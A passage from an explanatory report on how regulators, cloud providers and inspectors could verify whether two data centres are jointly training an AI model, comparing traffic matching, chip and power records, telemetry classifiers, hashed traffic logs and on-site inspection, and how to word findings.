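Knowing the customers also helps by reducing the number of pairs to compare. Suppose the 200 sites in the example serve 50 customers with four sites each, and every joint run belongs to a single customer. The provider then compares only six pairs per customer, or 300 in total. Five of these pairs are training jointly, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability that a matched pair is training jointly is 60%, before allowing for lookalikes. There would be about three false alarms instead of 199. Seferis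 and Fist are willing to accept some unnecessary inspections partly because so few companies can afford to train frontier models.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that this proposal works only if each provider can reliably classify its own workloads. Their classifier uses routine chip readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. About 97% of the workloads it flagged were training, but training was common in the test data. If only 1% of a provider's workloads were training, about 25% of flagged workloads would be training at the same error rates. The traffic check would probably remove many of the false flags, since most wrongly flagged workloads wouldn't exchange hundreds of terabytes with another suspected training workload.

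### Why the verdicts on detection differ

Rahman judges that monitoring internet traffic appears to favour a determined evader, though more research is needed. Rahman considers a different observer from Seferis and Fist, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two papers. Rahman's observer is a regulator that watches internet traffic from outside and must work out which connections belong to AI sites. In Seferis and Fist's paper, the observers are cloud providers, which already know which machines each customer rents and how much computation those machines perform.

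The two papers also assume very different scales. Seferis and Fist expect each part of a split frontier run to be a large cloud workload. Rahman considers sites with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Parshall estimates that such a site uses about 26 kilowatts, and that roughly 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

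If a regulator treated each of those buildings as a possible site, it would have about 445 billion pairs to compare. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 445,000 false matches. If 100 of the buildings were training one model, they would form 4,950 real pairs. At a 90% detection rate, only about 1% of the flagged pairs would be real.

An outside observer of a few large, known data centres falls between these cases. The observer has far fewer pairs to compare than in Rahman's scenario, but lacks the customer and computation records that Seferis and Fist rely on. This case best fits the view of Kryś and colleagues that detection will be hard unless providers share information. They describe work on detection methods as preliminary.

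## Evidence that could confirm or refute the suspicion

An observer whose traffic records match needs evidence that would look different if the sites weren't training together. The hardest alternative to exclude is that one operator is training a separate model at each site, saving both at the same moments and backing up each model at the other site. Longer traffic records won't exclude this, but other evidence can, though most of it requires more access to the sites. It makes sense to start with the least intrusive evidence and stop once the question is settled.

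### Chip records

Before anyone contacts the operator, sales, export and leasing records can show how many AI chips each site has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres function as a single data centre. If the records are unreliable, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras, which requires access to the sites but no new technology.

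The number of chips at a site limits how much it can have contributed to a training run. Parshall assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and that a training run achieves 40% of this. In the earlier example of a run split across two sites, each site contributed 6 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in 27 days, a site would need about 3,250 H100s. Even at full speed, a site with 500 H100s could do less than 40% of that work in the same period.

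If site B has only storage servers, the traffic is probably replication or backup. If both sites have enough chips, the observer learns much less, since the chips may be serving customers or training two different models.

### Power measurements

An electricity company can provide the site's power use without entering the building. Parshall estimates that each H100 adds about 1.6 kilowatts at the meter, including cooling, so 3,250 busy chips would draw about 5.2 megawatts. A site that averaged 1 megawatt over the month can't have kept them all busy. Commercial meters typically log energy every 15 minutes or every hour, which is often enough for this check but not to show training steps.

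A faster power meter can show individual training steps. Thousands of chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange data. Because they do this at the same time, the site's total load rises and falls once per step.

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute power traces. In some, most of the power went to one large training run, and in the others it went to a busy inference service. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases.

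The frequency of steps in a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the run for hours. The researchers' method cuts each trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches for a path through the pieces that follows strong frequencies without jumping far from one piece to the next. If the average strength along the best path exceeds a threshold, the method reports training.

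The test detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm varied widely. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly. The meter must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues state that their method detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. A scientific program that repeats one calculation could trigger it, as could an inference service that receives requests at regular intervals. The hardware can also produce a rhythm. The power controller of one Nvidia A100 chip added a cycle of roughly two to three seconds whenever the load varied. The method would also detect small training jobs that the rules allow.

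The false-alarm rate may differ at a real site, because the researchers designed the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against measurements. The absence of a rhythm is also weak evidence of innocence if the operator has installed equipment to smooth the load, as some do to protect the grid. Deliberate concealment was less successful in the simulations, where the most effective strategy escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day. In a small experiment, that strategy required 93% more computation.

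The method searches for steps between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, so it would miss the ten-second steps in the worked example and the 10- to 16-second steps in the three logged jobs that Parshall studied. Parshall added the power logs of these jobs to real recordings from two campus electricity networks and searched for slower rhythms. When a 16-chip job drew all its power from one of the three lines that supply a building, the detector found it in every hour at the building's meter, but it often missed the job when the power was drawn evenly from all three.

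False alarms mostly stayed near the target of one a day, but in a few tests they were 7 to 13 times as common because the background load changed from week to week. A large site with its own meter should be an easier case, since training would make up most of the load.

### Matching power with traffic

Fast power readings from both sites, compared with the traffic between them, could link that traffic to the AI chips. In the original DiLoCo, the chips stop during each exchange, so power in the worked example should drop at both sites for about 107 seconds in every 1,107, during the traffic burst. An ordinary storage backup wouldn't cause this drop, because the chips can keep working while a storage server sends data.

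Comparing the two sites' power records could also show whether one site waits for the other. If site A takes 980 seconds to finish its 100 steps and site B takes 1,000, A has to wait 20 seconds before every exchange. A's power draw would fall before the traffic starts, and the length of the wait would change whenever either site sped up or slowed down. This pattern would suggest a shared training run, because independent runs don't need to wait for each other.

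| Activity | Power drops during the bursts | The faster site waits for the slower |
|---|---|---|
| Joint run with the original DiLoCo | Yes | Yes |
| Storage snapshots sent by the clock | No | No |
| Two independent runs that pause to save | Yes | No |
| Two separate runs that one scheduler pauses together | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows why matching cadences in all three records still don't prove joint training. A scheduler could pause both runs, save both models, send each copy to the other site and then restart them. This would produce the power drops at A and B and the traffic between them. B would also wait if A were late, even though the two models never exchanged a gradient. Three matches are little better than one at ruling out this explanation, because the same schedule would cause them all.

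If the chips keep working during an exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, power may not drop. The observer can count training steps instead. If each fragment of the model crosses the link once every 100 steps, the power record should show 100 pulses between transfers of the same fragment, even when the steps get longer. This test would rule out a job that runs on a fixed time schedule, but not two separate runs that each save a checkpoint every 100 steps.

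Electrical loads also change together more often than they would by chance. Parshall counted 1,773 cases in one week where two loads on neighbouring building meters at the California Institute of Technology jumped within two seconds of each other. Independent loads would have produced about 995. An observer of two sites on one grid should therefore compare their power records with time-shifted copies, as with traffic.

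These signals are still predictions. According to Parshall, nobody has published power measurements from a DiLoCo-style run or recorded how one run's exchanges affect power at several sites.

### The operator's explanation and job logs

The next step is to ask the operator, who may confirm a joint run that is legal and already declared. If the operator does not confirm this, the observer needs an explanation specific enough to check. An answer such as "routine replication" gives the observer very little to test. If the operator says it trains two models with 24 billion parameters and stores each one's checkpoints at the other site, the observer can check for 336-gigabyte transfers, two sets of job records and a saved file for every burst.

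Job logs should list the chips that each job used, when it started and stopped, and when it saved its progress. If the log for one site shows a five-minute failure, the next burst in the traffic record should be late. Agreement between the logs and the traffic record is limited evidence, because the operator has its own traffic records and could write logs to fit them. A contradiction is more informative, though it may only reflect poor record-keeping.

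Logs also allow *compute accounting*, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as checking that declared jobs leave too little chip time for a violation. Over 27 days, 3,250 chips provide about 2.1 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 1.5 million of them, the remaining 0.6 million would be enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the 6 × 10²⁴ in the example. This rules out a large undeclared job, but not a joint run that the operator logged as two separate ones, because the chip-hours would be the same.

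Staff may know whether the suspicion is correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple methods with precedents, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer can say whether two apparently separate jobs were one, which a power meter cannot show, but the observer should still check that statement against other evidence.

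### Chip telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, mentioned earlier, uses nine routine chip readings, known as *telemetry*, taken once per second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the model, its data or its code.

If telemetry shows that the chips at both sites were training during the exchanges, the observer can rule out several workloads with similar traffic, such as a weather simulation split between the sites or an inference service that sends cached attention data. Reinforcement learning in which one site only generates answers also becomes unlikely. Two separate training runs remain possible, because the telemetry classifier detects whether a chip is training but doesn't identify the model. The classifier was tested on machines with at most eight chips,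 so its accuracy across a whole site is unknown. On the hardest disguised workloads, which it hadn't seen before, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

These results also depend on honest readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections for cases in which the operator owns the hardware:

- The readings must come from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter.
- The hardware must sign them, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier.
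- The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version.

A cloud provider that monitors a customer starts from a better position, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine.

Verifiers could instead attach their own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current probe on a single chip's power supply and 1,610 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97% accuracy for this approach.

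*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar probe to check the operator's explanation. The verifier compares the current with the declared work, using earlier recordings of permitted workloads as a reference. The operator could undermine this reference by secretly training a model while the verifier is recording it, and the researchers also tested this case. Both studies used one chip at a time. Probes throughout a data centre would be much more intrusive than one meter on its supply.

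### Disclosure of selected traffic

None of the evidence so far reveals what the sites sent each other. *Hashed traffic logs* would let a secure facility check this without showing the data to the observer. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same data always produce the same hash, finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

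In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a network tap hashes each group of packets that passes through it. The verifier receives only the hashes and records when each one arrives, while the operator keeps the data. The hashes commit the operator to one version of what crossed the link.

The verifier can later select some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to the secure facility. If the packets were encrypted when they passed the tap, the operator also supplies the stored keys. The facility recalculates the hashes to confirm that the data are genuine, then reruns the computation that supposedly produced the data and compares the results.

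The earlier single-parameter example shows how this could settle the question. The parameter started at 1.00 at both sites and reached 0.90 at A and 0.94 at B, and both sites then continued from the average, 0.92. Suppose the operator claims that A trained alone and only sent backups to B. The disclosed data should then contain 0.90, and the next backup should contain the value that A reaches by continuing training from 0.90. The facility can rerun those steps to check. If the sites were averaging their updates, A continued from 0.92, and the rerun won't reproduce the next transfer.

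The same method can confirm a joint run. If the disclosed data contain changes of −0.10 from A and −0.06 from B, the facility can combine them and test whether A's next update was computed from the result, 0.92. With billions of parameters, an accidental match is practically impossible.

Timing can't distinguish these cases, because the difference lies only in the numbers that the sites send and the computation that explains those numbers.

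The verifier can check a random sample of transfers instead of all of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. An operator who passed off a whole joint training run as backups would be much easier to catch, because nearly every burst would be inconsistent with that explanation.

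The resources required depend on the type of training. In the worked example, rerunning the 100 steps between exchanges would take 1,000 seconds on as many chips as the site used, or nearly three hours on a tenth as many. The operator would have to store about 790 terabytes of outgoing data per site for the low-communication run. If the sites exchanged gradients at every step, this would rise to about 315,000 terabytes.

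Nobody has yet built the full system. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for inference traffic and leave the rerun itself to other work. Exact reruns are difficult because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and even the tiniest resulting rounding difference changes the hash. The facility would have to allow for small differences when comparing the numbers or use software that always gives the same result. Cankaya and colleagues report that such software already exists for inference. An operator might also prepare false data and code that pass a partial rerun, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such fakes as an open problem.

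The tap also has to be in place before the traffic passes, because an observer can't compute hashes of the traffic from old flow records. An operator who can't produce the data behind a hash may be breaking an agreement, but that doesn't show that the sites trained together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct record, in which a secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to gradients and other results showing how much computation went into them. Receipts could also include hashes of the training data. A verifier could trace the receipts from the finished model back to the start of training and add up the computation from every site to get the total that legal thresholds depend on.

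### Inspection

Inspectors inside both sites can check the earlier evidence directly by counting chips, looking for cables that bypass the tap and confirming that the logged jobs ran on the machines in question.

Inspectors can also compare the models at the two sites. Right after an exchange in the original DiLoCo, both sites hold the same parameters. Approved software could hash the parameters at each site, so that inspectors see only the hashes. If the hashes match after several exchanges and differ in between, the sites are repeatedly synchronising copies of one model. Two-way traffic would help rule out one site overwriting the other's copy. Comparing hashes is probably the simplest way to rule out two separate models whose checkpoints follow a shared schedule.

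A mismatch is less conclusive than a match, since different chips may round numbers differently. If the training method exchanges the model in fragments, each fragment must be compared just after it is exchanged.

Inspectors can also experiment by pausing site A for five minutes at a moment they choose at random. An existing timetable could not explain a matching delay at site B. With 3,250 chips, site A would lose about 270 chip-hours. If B waits, its work depends on A's. However, a scheduler that coordinates two separate runs could also make B wait, so the inspectors would need to compare the parameters too.

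### How to word a finding

A finding should claim no more than its evidence supports. The table lists the least evidence that each wording needs.

| Wording | Least evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The sites exchange data regularly." | Records that identify both ends of the transfers over many cycles | What the data are |
| "The sites' activity is coordinated." | A match that passes the shift test, with irregular delays that appear at both sites | Whether the sites affect each other or follow a shared schedule |
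| "The pattern is consistent with joint training." | The evidence above, transfers of a suitable size and direction, and enough AI chips at both sites | Every lookalike that the observer hasn't excluded |
| "Both sites were training while they exchanged data." | Reliable telemetry from both sites, or job logs that independent measurements support | Whether they trained one model or two |
| "The sites probably trained a model jointly." | The evidence above and specific evidence against separate models, such as a credible account from staff | The remaining explanations, with an estimate of how likely they are |
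| "The sites trained a model jointly." | Reruns that show each site using the other's updates, repeated parameter matches after two-way exchanges, or the operator's confirmation with supporting records | How much computation the run used |
| "The joint run crossed the legal threshold." | Proof of the joint run and a verified total of the computation at all sites | Whether the developer met its legal duties |

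"Consistent with joint training" is the easiest wording to misread, because readers may take it to mean that joint training is probable. An observer who uses it should name the other explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

Negative findings need the same care. To report that they found no sign of joint training, investigators need only a negative test and a description of the kinds of training it could have detected. They can conclude that the sites did not train a model jointly only if the evidence rules out every plausible method, for example because a site has far too few chips or because verified logs account for both the chip time and the traffic.
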